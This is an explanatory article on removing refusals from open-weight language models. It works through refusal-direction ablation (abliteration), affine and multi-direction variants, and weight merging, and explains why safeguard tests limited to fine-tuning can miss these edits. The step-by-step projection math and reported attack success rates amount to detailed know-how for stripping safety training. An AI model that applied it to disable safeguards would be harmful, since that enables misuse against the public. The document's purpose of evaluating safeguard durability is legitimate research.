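# Removing refusals from open-weight models by refusal-direction ablation and model merging, and why fine-tuning tests can miss it

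## What does it mean to remove refusals without training?

Refusal removal is any change to a language model, or to the way it runs, that makes it answer requests it would otherwise decline. The most familiar method is further training. Two other methods take less compute and require no training by the person using them. One projects a single direction, called the refusal direction, out of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The other averages those weights with the weights of an uncensored model, a published variant whose makers deliberately weakened or removed its refusals. Both matter for AI safety because researchers who design safeguards for downloadable models have mostly tested those safeguards against further training.

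### Open weights

An open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen models or OpenAI's gpt-oss, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. A closed model runs only on servers its developer controls, which lets the developer filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found excessive sycophancy and encouragement of self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

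Developers can release a content filter with an open-weight model, but users can leave it off. The remaining safeguards are those the developer builds into the weights to prevent harmful use, most often by training the model to refuse. Cleverly worded prompts can get past these safeguards in both open and closed models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that only open-weight models are vulnerable to changes to their weights or internal states, because users of closed models cannot access either.

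### Weight matrices and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two additions that a layer makes at token position $i$ roughly as follows:

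$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_{1:i}), \qquad x_i' = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

Attention (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

Most of the parameters are in weight matrices, tables of numbers that turn one vector into another by multiplication. The embedding matrix writes the first vector to the residual stream, and the output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks also write to it. Layers pass information to each other only through this stream, so a projection edit that restricts what these matrices can write also restricts what every later layer can read.

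### Gradient training and training to refuse

Gradient training is how developers set the numbers in the first place. They choose a loss $L$, a single number that measures how far the model's output falls from the output they want. They then calculate how a tiny change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and move all the parameters $\theta$ a small step downhill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

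Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient. A training run repeats this update many times. Training is end-to-end when the gradient is calculated from the error in the final output back through every layer, so that the change to each matrix depends on what the others do.

A language model is first pretrained on as much as trillions of tokens of text, then fine-tuned on far less data to become an assistant that refuses some requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample replies, including refusals. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, also list preference methods: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of reply that people rate highly, and direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward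 model. Models trained in these ways still comply with some harmful requests, and users complain about over-refusal, the refusal of harmless ones.

The same update rule can undo what the model learned. A fine-tuning attack tries to remove a safeguard through further gradient training, for instance on examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

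A model can fail to explain how to make a nerve agent because it refuses to or because it doesn't know how. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing safeguards under modification, calls these refusal-based and ignorance-based safeguards. Almost every argument about weight edits depends on which of the two a model has.

Refusal training seems to leave most of a model's knowledge intact. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. Kuo and colleagues add that attackers who fine-tune a model often only remove its refusals, without teaching it anything new. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder*, Young (2026) reviews mechanistic evidence, including a study in which preference training left a model's capacity for toxic text in place and taught the model to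 bypass it.

The projection edit is perhaps the most direct evidence that the material for harmful answers was already in the model's weights. Arditi and colleagues used no examples of harmful answers to make the edit, and it only removes something from the weights, yet the edited models wrote harmful answers. A merge does not support the same conclusion, because the second model may have added the knowledge.

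Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it competent at the tasks it used to refuse. Young cites an experiment in which projecting out a single vector raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

Developers who don't want a model to learn dangerous information can filter it out of the pretraining data. The evidence that Casper and colleagues review suggests that filtering works best when it covers a whole scientific or engineering domain, and that it does not make simpler tendencies such as refusal durable. Filtering greatly reduced some models' knowledge of biological risks, but one attempt on gpt-oss had no useful effect. Even a model that knew nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper.

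Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that low information at release does not by itself guarantee slow relearning. They construct a case in which both of their information measures equal zero, yet the model recovers the capability in one gradient step. Real filtered models may do much better than this example, so the proof leaves open how well filtering works in practice. Even so, projection cannot overcome ignorance the way it overcomes refusal, because removing refusals does not supply an answer the model never had.

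### The ways to weaken refusals

Hossain and colleagues use "tampering" to mean changing a model's weights or its latent representations, the vectors it computes while running. The main kinds of tampering differ in whether they change the weights and whether they involve training.

| Change | New weights? | End-to-end training? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Training on compliant replies |
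| Projection | Yes | No | Removing the refusal direction from weight matrices |
| Model merging | Yes | Not in the merge itself | Averaging with an uncensored model |
| Run-time intervention | No | No | Removing the refusal direction from the residual stream as the model runs |

Projection and merging both edit a model's weights without training. So do some operations used for other reasons, such as pruning, which deletes weights, and many forms of quantisation, which stores them at lower precision. Casper and colleagues list pruning and quantisation among the changes that can impair safety. Fine-tuning can also erode refusals by accident, for example when a company adapts a model to its own harmless documents.

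Run-time interventions also include prefilling, in which the user writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues it. The table does not include ordinary jailbreak prompts, because they change only the input.

Arditi and colleagues show that editing a model's weights to remove the refusal direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, along with any output biases, is mathematically equivalent to removing it from the stream at every step while the model runs. The weight edit is more convenient because it yields an ordinary model file that its maker can publish and others can run without special software. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a model with 70 billion parameters at under $5.

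The boundary of "training-free" is unclear. Young defines abliteration, the popular name for refusal-direction ablation in the weights, broadly enough to include newer related methods, provided they need no end-to-end gradient training. One of these, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, doesn't use directions. It solves a separate optimisation problem for each weight matrix it targets, to find a correction that makes the matrix's output for harmful requests more like its output for harmless ones. The solver uses gradients, but they concern only that matrix's output, and it doesn't backpropagate error from the model's final answer. A safeguard tester who sorts attacks into "gradient-based" and "gradient-free" would have trouble classifying it. "No end-to-end training" is a more useful criterion, though it also gives little indication of how much computation or searching an edit required.

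Averaging the weights of two models involves no training, but the uncensored model in the merge may comply with requests because someone else fine-tuned it to. "Without training" therefore describes only the merging step and may not be true of the models that went into it.

### From uncensored fine-tunes to automated tools

In 2023, hobbyists were already publishing uncensored models, made by fine-tuning on chat data with the refusals removed. Academic papers that year showed that training on malicious examples could undo a model's guardrails with little loss of general ability, and that even harmless training data could weaken them.

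A 2024 forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, introduced the refusal direction and previewed a paper by Arditi and colleagues. The full paper, which was out by 18 June, covered 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They presented it that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Practitioners quickly adopted the weight edit and named it abliteration, a blend of "ablate" and "obliterate".

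Defenders were focused on a different threat, fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them. It treated restricting weapons knowledge and training refusals as separate applications, consistent with the distinction between a model that doesn't know something and one that refuses to say it.

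Since 2025, automated tools have done much of the work that abliteration used to require of users. A run can take as little as a few minutes, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). In the article, the head of an AI security company says that a job once suited to a senior data scientist now needs only a cheap laptop. Members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models in April 2026. The developer of one of the automated tools told the reporters that AI models are simply tools, and that a few large companies should not decide what they may discuss. Security researchers and police also have uses for abliterated models, such as simulating possible terrorist attacks.

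### Durability

Durability, or tamper resistance, is how well a safeguard survives changes to a model's weights after release. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make this laborious. Durability is therefore relative to a particular set of changes and a limit on the resources used to make them.

The measure that Hossain and colleagues use can be put in a line. Let $T$ be the set of changes within an attacker's budget, $H$ the harmfulness of the model's replies and $U$ its general ability. The worst case is then

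$$\max_{t \in T} H(t(\theta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(t(\theta)) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,U(\theta)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the loss of ability that the tester will tolerate. The constraint is there because a badly damaged model may comply with everything and help with nothing. A lower maximum means a more durable safeguard. If the tester fills $T$ with fine-tuning runs alone, the result is only a floor under the real risk: adding projections and merges to the set can raise the maximum and can never lower it.

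A floor would still be informative if models that resist one kind of change tended to resist the others. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) gives some evidence that they do. Across 65 models and 11 attacks, the attacks' successes varied together along a few dimensions, which suggests that different attacks exploit related mechanisms, although even fine-tuning attacks differed considerably from one another. But the study measured success as improvement on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, and the same pattern may not hold for refusals.

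Kuo and colleagues measured refusals on two safeguards designed to withstand fine-tuning. Refusal-direction ablation and prefilling raised the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge finds the modified model answered harmfully, from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. For ablation, they counted a request as answered if any of many edited versions of the model answered it, which inflates the success rate. Still, the result suggests that one test can't substitute for another. A correlation across many models is also weak evidence about a model that its developers trained specifically to pass the fine-tuning test. Passing that test may not indicate how such a model would fare under a projection or a merge.

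## How does projecting out a refusal direction work?

A chat model's residual-stream vectors differ, on average, between harmful and harmless requests. The refusal direction is the direction of that difference. Projecting it out means subtracting from every vector in the stream its component along that direction. The arithmetic takes a couple of lines, but it is harder to establish whether refusal depends on only one direction. The answer affects how much a tester can learn from removing one.

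### From two averages to one direction

Let $h(x)$ be the residual stream that a prompt $x$ produces at some layer, after the model has read the request and before it starts to reply. Let $A$ be a set of harmful prompts and $B$ a set of harmless ones. The two mean activations, and the direction between them, are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x), \qquad \nu = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x), \qquad r = \frac{\mu - \nu}{\lVert \mu - \nu \rVert}$$

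Dividing by the length $\lVert \mu - \nu \rVert$ makes $r$ a unit vector, which keeps only the direction of the difference. The length is the distance between the average harmful state and the average harmless one. It matters when adding the direction to a model but not when removing it.

The formula compares harmful requests with harmless ones and doesn't use the model's replies, so $r$ picks up any systematic difference between the two sets, including their topics. Young cites a study in which harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones by topic gave no working refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect when they intervene on it, and they concede that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

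Every layer has its own difference in means. Arditi and colleagues computed many candidate directions for each model and used the one that worked best on held-out prompts as that model's refusal direction.

### Subtracting the direction from a vector

To ablate the direction, take a residual-stream vector $h$ and subtract its component along $r$:

$$h' = h - r\,(r \cdot h)$$

The dot product $r \cdot h$ is a number that measures how far $h$ extends in the direction of $r$. Multiplying $r$ by that number gives the part of $h$ to remove.

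Suppose, in two dimensions, that $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, and $h = (5, 0)$. Then $r \cdot h = 0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 0 = 3$, so the component of $h$ along $r$ is $3r = (1.8, 2.4)$. Subtracting it leaves $h' = (3.2, -2.4)$, which has no component along $r$ because $r \cdot h' = 1.92 - 1.92 = 0$. Both coordinates changed because $r$ does not line up with either axis. A direction in a model also usually spreads over many coordinates, and no single number in the stream represents refusal.

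The toy example loses half its dimensions. A real stream has thousands and loses one.

Arditi and colleagues apply the subtraction at every layer and every token position. Otherwise a later layer could simply write the component back.

### Moving the subtraction into the weights

Suppose a matrix $W$ takes an input $u$ and adds $Wu$ to the residual stream. The weight edit replaces it with

$$W' = (I - rr^\top)\,W$$

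where $I$ is the identity matrix and $rr^\top$ is the matrix that keeps only the component along $r$. One line shows why this agrees with the run-time version:

$$W'u = (I - rr^\top)\,Wu = Wu - r\,(r \cdot Wu)$$

The right-hand side is the ablation formula with $Wu$ in place of $h$. The residual stream at any point is a sum of such contributions, so if none of them has a component along $r$, the stream has none either. $r$ must be projected out of every contribution, including the output biases and, in models that have them, the positional embeddings, because any one left out can add a component along $r$ back to the stream.

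With the numbers from before, let $W$ be the matrix with 5 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The input $(1, 0)$ gives $(5, 0)$. The edited matrix is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 3.2 & -2.4 \\ -2.4 & 1.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the same input now gives $(3.2, -2.4)$, exactly what ablation gave. No input can make this matrix write along $r$, since both of its columns are perpendicular to it.

The order of multiplication matters. In this notation, $W(I - rr^\top)$ would remove $r$ from the matrix's input but still allow $r$ in its output. Kuo and colleagues print the projection in that order, while this section uses the same form as Arditi and colleagues.

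The change to each matrix, $-r(r^\top W)$, has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole procedure as a single closed-form edit that requires no optimisation once $r$ is known.

The equivalence breaks down in some recent architectures, which normalise a block's output before adding it to the stream. Young notes that part of an ablated direction still gets through in such blocks. The normalisation multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, which can give the output a component along $r$ again. If the factors were 1 and 0.5, the clean output $(3.2, -2.4)$ would become $(3.2, -1.2)$, which has a component of 0.96 along $r$. If an edit looks weak on one of these models, the normalisation may be the reason, rather than how the developer trained the model to refuse. Projecting $r$ out of the stream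 itself at run time avoids the problem.

### The evidence for a single direction

Arditi and colleagues tested two predictions on 13 chat models from five families. Removing the direction should make a model answer harmful requests if the direction is necessary for refusal, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests if it is sufficient.

The removal test used 100 harmful instructions and scored each model's replies in two ways. The refusal score checks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The safety score comes from Llama Guard 2, a model Meta trained to recognise harmful content. The test used both because a reply can avoid every stock phrase and still be gibberish or harmless. The unedited models refused nearly every instruction. Removing the direction reduced refusals and increased unsafe replies across the models.

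For the addition test they used 100 harmless instructions and added the full difference vector, at its original length, at one layer:

$$h' = h + (\mu - \nu)$$

The models then refused requests they would normally answer. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to give three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

Passing both tests is stronger evidence than passing either alone. Almost any large enough change to a model's activations will stop it from refusing, because the model will no longer respond sensibly to anything, but reversing the sign of such a change would not produce fluent refusals.

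Arditi and colleagues then tested the weight edit on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set with its own classifier. The HarmBench protocol includes each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Anyone who holds the weights can leave this prompt out, so the team also ran the edited models without it. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

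| Model | Unedited, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

On Qwen, the edit did about as well as attacks that search for a separate adversarial string for every request. On Llama-2, the result depended almost entirely on the system prompt. The attack success rate for the 70B model was 4.4% with the default system prompt and 62.9% without it, so a tester who kept the default might have called the model robust even though an attacker could delete the prompt. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's does not, but further analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the wording alone doesn't explain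 the difference between the models.

There is also some evidence that unedited models use the direction. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to a human reader, that gets a model to answer a harmful request when added to the end of it. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues found that one suffix lowered the stream's alignment with the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. With the adversarial suffix, the attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The finding covers one suffix on one small model, and Arditi and colleagues present it as preliminary.

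They are also cautious about the main result, calling the paper an existence proof. They say their way of finding the direction is probably not the best and that every measure of coherence they used is flawed. They also warn that larger or later models might behave differently, though Young found that newer releases did not become uniformly harder to edit. The edited models mostly kept their general ability, but their scores consistently fell on a test of truthfulness.

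The experiments show that each model tested has at least one direction whose removal suppresses refusal. There may be other such directions, and some kinds of refusal may not depend on this one.

### Is zero the right place to stop?

The first objection is that ablation sets the component along $r$ to the wrong value. Subtracting $r(r \cdot h)$ sets it to zero, but Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that zero has no special meaning here. Typical activations are often far from the origin, and the average harmless prompt may have a sizeable component along $r$. Ablation removes that component too, so it disturbs activations on harmless prompts and can push those on harmful prompts past the harmless average, to values the model doesn't normally produce.

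Their correction puts the harmless component back:

$$h' = h - r\,(r \cdot h) + r\,(r \cdot \nu) + \alpha\,(\mu - \nu)$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives every vector the component along $r$ that the average harmless prompt has, and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives it the average harmful prompt's component. The edit is affine because it is a linear function plus a constant, the term in $\nu$. In the toy example, if the harmless mean has a component of 2 along $r$, the affine edit at $\alpha = 0$ takes $(5, 0)$ to $(4.4, -0.8)$, which is closer to the original vector than the $(3.2, -2.4)$ that ablation produces.

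Marshall and colleagues tested this on ten open-weight models. On an RWKV model, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer like those Arditi and colleagues studied, plain ablation reduced the output to strings of digits and fragments, while the affine edit produced a coherent answer to a harmful request. On Llama 3 8B, the chance of refusal depended mostly on $\alpha$ with the affine method, but it still depended on whether the prompt was harmful when the refusal vector was simply added. Control was imperfect, as the best values of $\alpha$ were slightly below 0 and slightly above 1.

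One model is weak evidence that the offset often matters this much, and plain ablation works on many transformers without it. But the result does show that if a model produces nonsense after a tester ablates the direction, the tester can't conclude that its refusals survived. The edit may have removed too much, and a version that restores the offset could work.

### More than one direction works

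Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, question whether there is only one refusal direction. They searched for directions by gradient descent, with the model's weights frozen, instead of averaging activations. Like the direction Arditi and colleagues found, each had to remove refusals when subtracted and cause them when added. It also had to leave replies to harmless prompts nearly unchanged.

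They found whole regions of directions that qualify. A refusal cone with perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ as its edges is the set

$$\{\,c_1 b_1 + \dots + c_N b_N \;:\; c_i \ge 0\,\}$$

leaving out the zero vector. With $N = 2$ it is a wedge; with $N = 3$ it resembles the corner of a room. The coefficients cannot be negative because the reverse of a refusal direction would work against refusal. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they found such cones with up to five dimensions. Quality fell as the dimension rose: when they sampled 256 directions from each cone, the worst of them had much lower attack success rates in the larger cones. Bigger Qwen models held up better than smaller ones, perhaps because a wider residual stream has more room for separate directions.

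The directions in a cone might still belong to one mechanism, even if they are perpendicular. If $a \cdot b = 0$, removing $b$ from the residual stream leaves the component along $a$ unchanged at that point. But the next layer reads the altered stream and may write a different amount of $a$. Wollschläger and colleagues took the difference in means and a direction perpendicular to it, ablated one of the two, and found the other weaker in later layers.

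So they proposed a stricter test. Two directions $a$ and $b$ are representationally independent if, at every layer,

$$\cos(h, a) = \cos(h_{-b},\, a) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(h, b) = \cos(h_{-a},\, b)$$

where $h_{-b}$ is the stream when the model runs with $b$ ablated, and the cosine measures how closely two vectors align. Several directions approximately met this condition and still removed refusals much better than random vectors did, although each new one worked less well than the last. On Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together kept raising the attack success rate, and four or more beat the ordinary difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers brought no such gain.

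Removing any one of several directions can be enough to make the model answer, perhaps because refusal requires a combined signal to pass some threshold. Removing one direction would then often bring the signal below the threshold, and removing several would do so more reliably. This is a guess, but it would fit both the cones and the gains from joint ablation.

The method is circular in a way that weakens the case for separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all their directions towards the same target replies, which they produced using the ordinary refusal direction. They say this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms, and that other regions might exist outside the cones.

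Because of the cones, an evaluator can conclude from a failed ablation only that one estimate of the refusal direction failed. Brugere and colleagues make the same point about defences that train a model to keep refusing after an attacker removes one estimated direction, because the attacker can estimate another from different prompts or from elsewhere in the model.

### Different directions, nearly the same effect

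Models refuse harmful requests, but they also refuse requests that are incomplete, that a text model can't carry out, or that assume the model has a body. A third group, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), computed a difference in means for each of 11 categories of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. On Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals clustered together, apart from those for missing information or capability.

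Yet adding any one of these directions had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters along each direction in turn and tested them on 200 prompts, half of which they should refuse. On Gemma, all 11 directions raised refusals of the prompts it should refuse to 92–100%, and over-refusal to 93–100%. The style of refusal varied with the direction. The direction for requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it isn't human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

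These figures are near the ceiling, which limits what they can show, because a model that refuses almost everything looks the same however it was steered. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker settings and found broadly the same trade-off, though the non-safety directions took effect a little more gradually. The direction for incomplete requests was an outlier on Qwen, giving 50% refusal and 47% over-refusal, about the same as the unsteered model.

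Removal told a different story. The next table gives the share of previously refused prompts that each model stopped refusing after ablation.

| Direction ablated | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety category | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Best single category for that model | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| One direction from all 11 categories pooled | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

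The method in the last row still removes only one direction, but estimates it differently. On Gemma, the choice of estimate determined whether ablation failed almost completely or removed four in five refusals. Joad and colleagues also found that ablating the safety direction made refusals collapse in most of the safety categories but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in the non-safety ones. The low figures in the first row fit poorly with that result, and the make-up of the pooled test may explain the gap.

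An analysis using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a small number of more interpretable features, suggests why such different directions behave alike. The refusal categories shared a core of features and added others particular to a style or subject. On this account, the 11 directions are different mixtures of overlapping features, and ablating a direction estimated from a single category may remove only part of the core.

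Refusal directions that have similar effects when added to a model's activations may not be interchangeable when removed, and attackers remove them. A low score from a single ablation could therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the estimate of the refusal direction was too narrow.

### How many dimensions does refusal have?

Young calls the recent evidence on the single-direction picture mixed. Some of the disagreement goes away when we distinguish how many directions can remove safety refusals from how many an attacker needs to project out at once. Many directions can work, but projecting out a single well-chosen one is often enough.

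Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) formalise the second question in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They call a behaviour $t$-dimensionally steerable if control over it improves as an intervention includes more directions, up to $t$, and then levels off. Control here means being able to both add and remove the behaviour while keeping the replies coherent. They tested one, two, three and five directions on Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was nearly as good as five on both models. Different ways of extracting that direction produced distinct vectors with comparable effects, which is consistent with the cones.

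They then instructed the models to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Ablating the safety direction barely affected these refusals. Directions taken from such general refusals didn't control them either, even five at a time: Llama kept refusing, and Qwen began to lose coherence. The refusal direction therefore doesn't control every kind of refusal. Two small models can't show how widely this holds, but it matters for test design because a refusal that comes from an instruction in the prompt may survive an edit that has removed the safety training's effect.

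Knowledge-based refusals, where the model declines because it doesn't know, seem to have their own direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding either this direction or the safety direction generally made models refuse more, though the size of the increase varied a lot between model families. In a matched pair of examples, adding the knowledge direction produced refusals about what the model knew, while adding the safety direction produced refusals about safety.

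In reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, refusal depends on that text as well as on activations. In experiments on 100 harmful requests, *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that keeping the chain of thought fixed partly counteracted changes to the residual stream. This effect weakened when the model could write a new chain of thought under the intervention. A compliant chain of thought also influenced the answer after the intervention had stopped. A test that edits the activations but reuses the old reasoning will therefore understate the risk. A weight edit is active while the model writes its reasoning, so the relevant test is one where the model writes new reasoning.

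### Using the same algebra against false refusals

Developers can also use the projection to target refusals of harmless requests. For example, Llama-2 7B refused to explain how to "kill the lights" in a room. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such refusals while keeping the model's other refusals.

A second difference in means, the false-refusal vector $w$, is taken between harmless requests that sound dangerous and ordinary harmless ones. Ablating $w$ directly made Llama-2 7B answer all the dangerous-sounding harmless requests in one test, but it also raised the model's compliance with truly harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%. The vector $w$ overlapped with the true refusal direction $r$, so removing one removed much of the other.

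Their remedy was to subtract the overlap before ablating anything:

$$w' = w - \lambda\, r\,(r \cdot w)$$

This applies the same projection formula to a direction instead of an activation. With $\lambda = 1$, the new vector is perpendicular to $r$. Ablating this new vector raised compliance with the dangerous-sounding requests from 14.8% to 65.6%, but with harmful ones only from 2.3% to 3.1%. Across five models from the Gemma and Llama families, the same approach raised compliance with the dangerous-sounding requests by between 13 and 51 percentage points. Compliance with harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a separate test set, rose by at most two points.

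The coefficient $\lambda$ is easy to confuse with the strength of the ablation. It sets how much of the true refusal direction comes out of $w$, so a lower value leaves more of $r$ in the vector and makes its removal affect more refusals. Strength is a separate setting, which one can write as

$$h' = h - \beta\, r\,(r \cdot h)$$

where $\beta = 1$ is full ablation and $\beta = 0.5$ removes half the component. In the toy example, half strength takes $(5, 0)$ to $(4.1, -1.2)$, whose component along $r$ is 1.5 instead of 3.

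Wang, Hu and colleagues use $\lambda$ to set how a model treats ambiguous requests, such as how to cut the head off a fish. At $\lambda = 0$ the vector is the original $w$, which let through nearly half of the harmful requests. Changing this one coefficient can therefore turn a repair for over-refusal into an edit that removes much of a model's safety training.

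## When does merging models remove refusals?

People merge models for ordinary reasons, such as combining skills in medicine and code without paying for more training. The merged model may lose refusals as a side effect, keep nearly all of them, or refuse more than it should. The arithmetic of merging explains some of these differences. The rest of the evidence comes from a few experiments, whose results depend heavily on what was merged.

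### Interpolation and task vectors

The simplest merge is linear interpolation. Take two models of the same architecture, with parameters $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and average them number by number:

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_A + \lambda\,\theta_B$$

The result is model A at $\lambda = 0$, model B at $\lambda = 1$, and their plain average at $\lambda = 0.5$.

Another common method adds task vectors. If several models started from the same parameters $\theta_0$, the task vector $\tau_k = \theta_k - \theta_0$ records everything that fine-tuning changed in model $k$, and the merge is

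$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_k \alpha_k \tau_k$$

For two models with a common ancestor, interpolation is the special case with coefficients $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + (1-\lambda)\,\tau_A + \lambda\,\tau_B$$

Merging keeps the ancestor's weights in full but shrinks each model's own changes, so it matters when the models learned to refuse. If $\theta_0$ is a chat model that already refuses, the merge keeps all of that training and adds other changes to it. If $\theta_0$ is a raw pretrained model and only A learned to refuse, the merge keeps only a $1-\lambda$ share of the changes that taught A to do so.

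The coefficients can also be negative. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that subtracting the task vector of safety training can recover an unaligned model. It also reports that aggressive subtraction to remove bias often damaged fluency and task performance.

### Why a common ancestor matters

Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a useless network. For example, a small network could take two positive numbers, $u$ and $v$, and output $u - v$. Its first hidden neuron holds $u$, its second holds $v$, and the output layer subtracts the second from the first. Another network could give the same answers by storing $v$ in its first neuron and $u$ in its second, then subtracting the first from the second. In the average of the two, both neurons hold $(u+v)/2$ and both output weights are zero, so the network outputs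 zero for every input.

Models fine-tuned from a shared ancestor mostly avoid this problem because their neurons stay in the same positions. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as often lying within a shared low-loss basin, a region of parameter settings where error stays low. A weighted average of two models' parameters within the basin usually gives a working model. Uncensored variants tend to have the required shared ancestor, since their makers usually start from the model whose refusals they want to remove.

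But low loss only means the merged model still predicts text well. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *AlignMerge*, point out that a merge can preserve loss and accuracy while eroding safety training.

### Averaging a model with its ablated copy

Suppose B is A with the refusal direction $r$ projected out, so that B has $(I - rr^\top)W$ wherever A has a matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream. Interpolating gives

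$$(1-\lambda)W + \lambda(I - rr^\top)W = W - \lambda\,rr^\top W = (I - \lambda\,rr^\top)W$$

Averaging a model with its abliterated copy, with weight $\lambda$ on the copy, is the same edit as ablating the direction at strength $\lambda$. This follows from arithmetic rather than experiment. In the earlier toy example, averaging the original output $(5, 0)$ and the ablated output $(3.2, -2.4)$ gives $(4.1, -1.2)$, which is the half-strength result.

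A similar result holds when A is a different fine-tune of the same ancestor. Since $r^\top(I - rr^\top) = 0$,

$$r^\top\big[(1-\lambda)W_A + \lambda(I - rr^\top)W_B\big] = (1-\lambda)\,r^\top W_A$$

For any given input, the merged matrix writes only $1-\lambda$ times as much along $r$ as A's matrix did. Someone who merges a legal fine-tune with an abliterated relative to blend their skills therefore also partially ablates $r$. How much this weakens the legal model's refusals depends on whether that model still refuses through $r$ or a direction close to it.

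Full ablation has the same effect in the weights as at run time, but partial ablation does not. Suppose 30 layers each write one unit along the refusal direction $r$, and ignore how later layers react to the change. Halving what every matrix writes along $r$ leaves 15 units in the residual stream. Halving the stream's component along $r$ after every layer leaves about one, because each halving also reduces what earlier layers wrote. A tester who uses partial run-time ablation to imitate a merge could therefore greatly overestimate the merge's effect.

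The identity applies to plain averaging. Other merging methods complicate it. TIES trims small changes and resolves sign conflicts between the models, DARE drops changes at random, and spherical interpolation (SLERP) follows an arc instead of a straight line, though the arc is practically straight when the models are very close together.

### Why refusals need not fall in proportion to $\lambda$

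Half the strength along $r$ need not mean half the refusals, partly because layers work in sequence. Even without any nonlinear functions, two merged layers multiply out to

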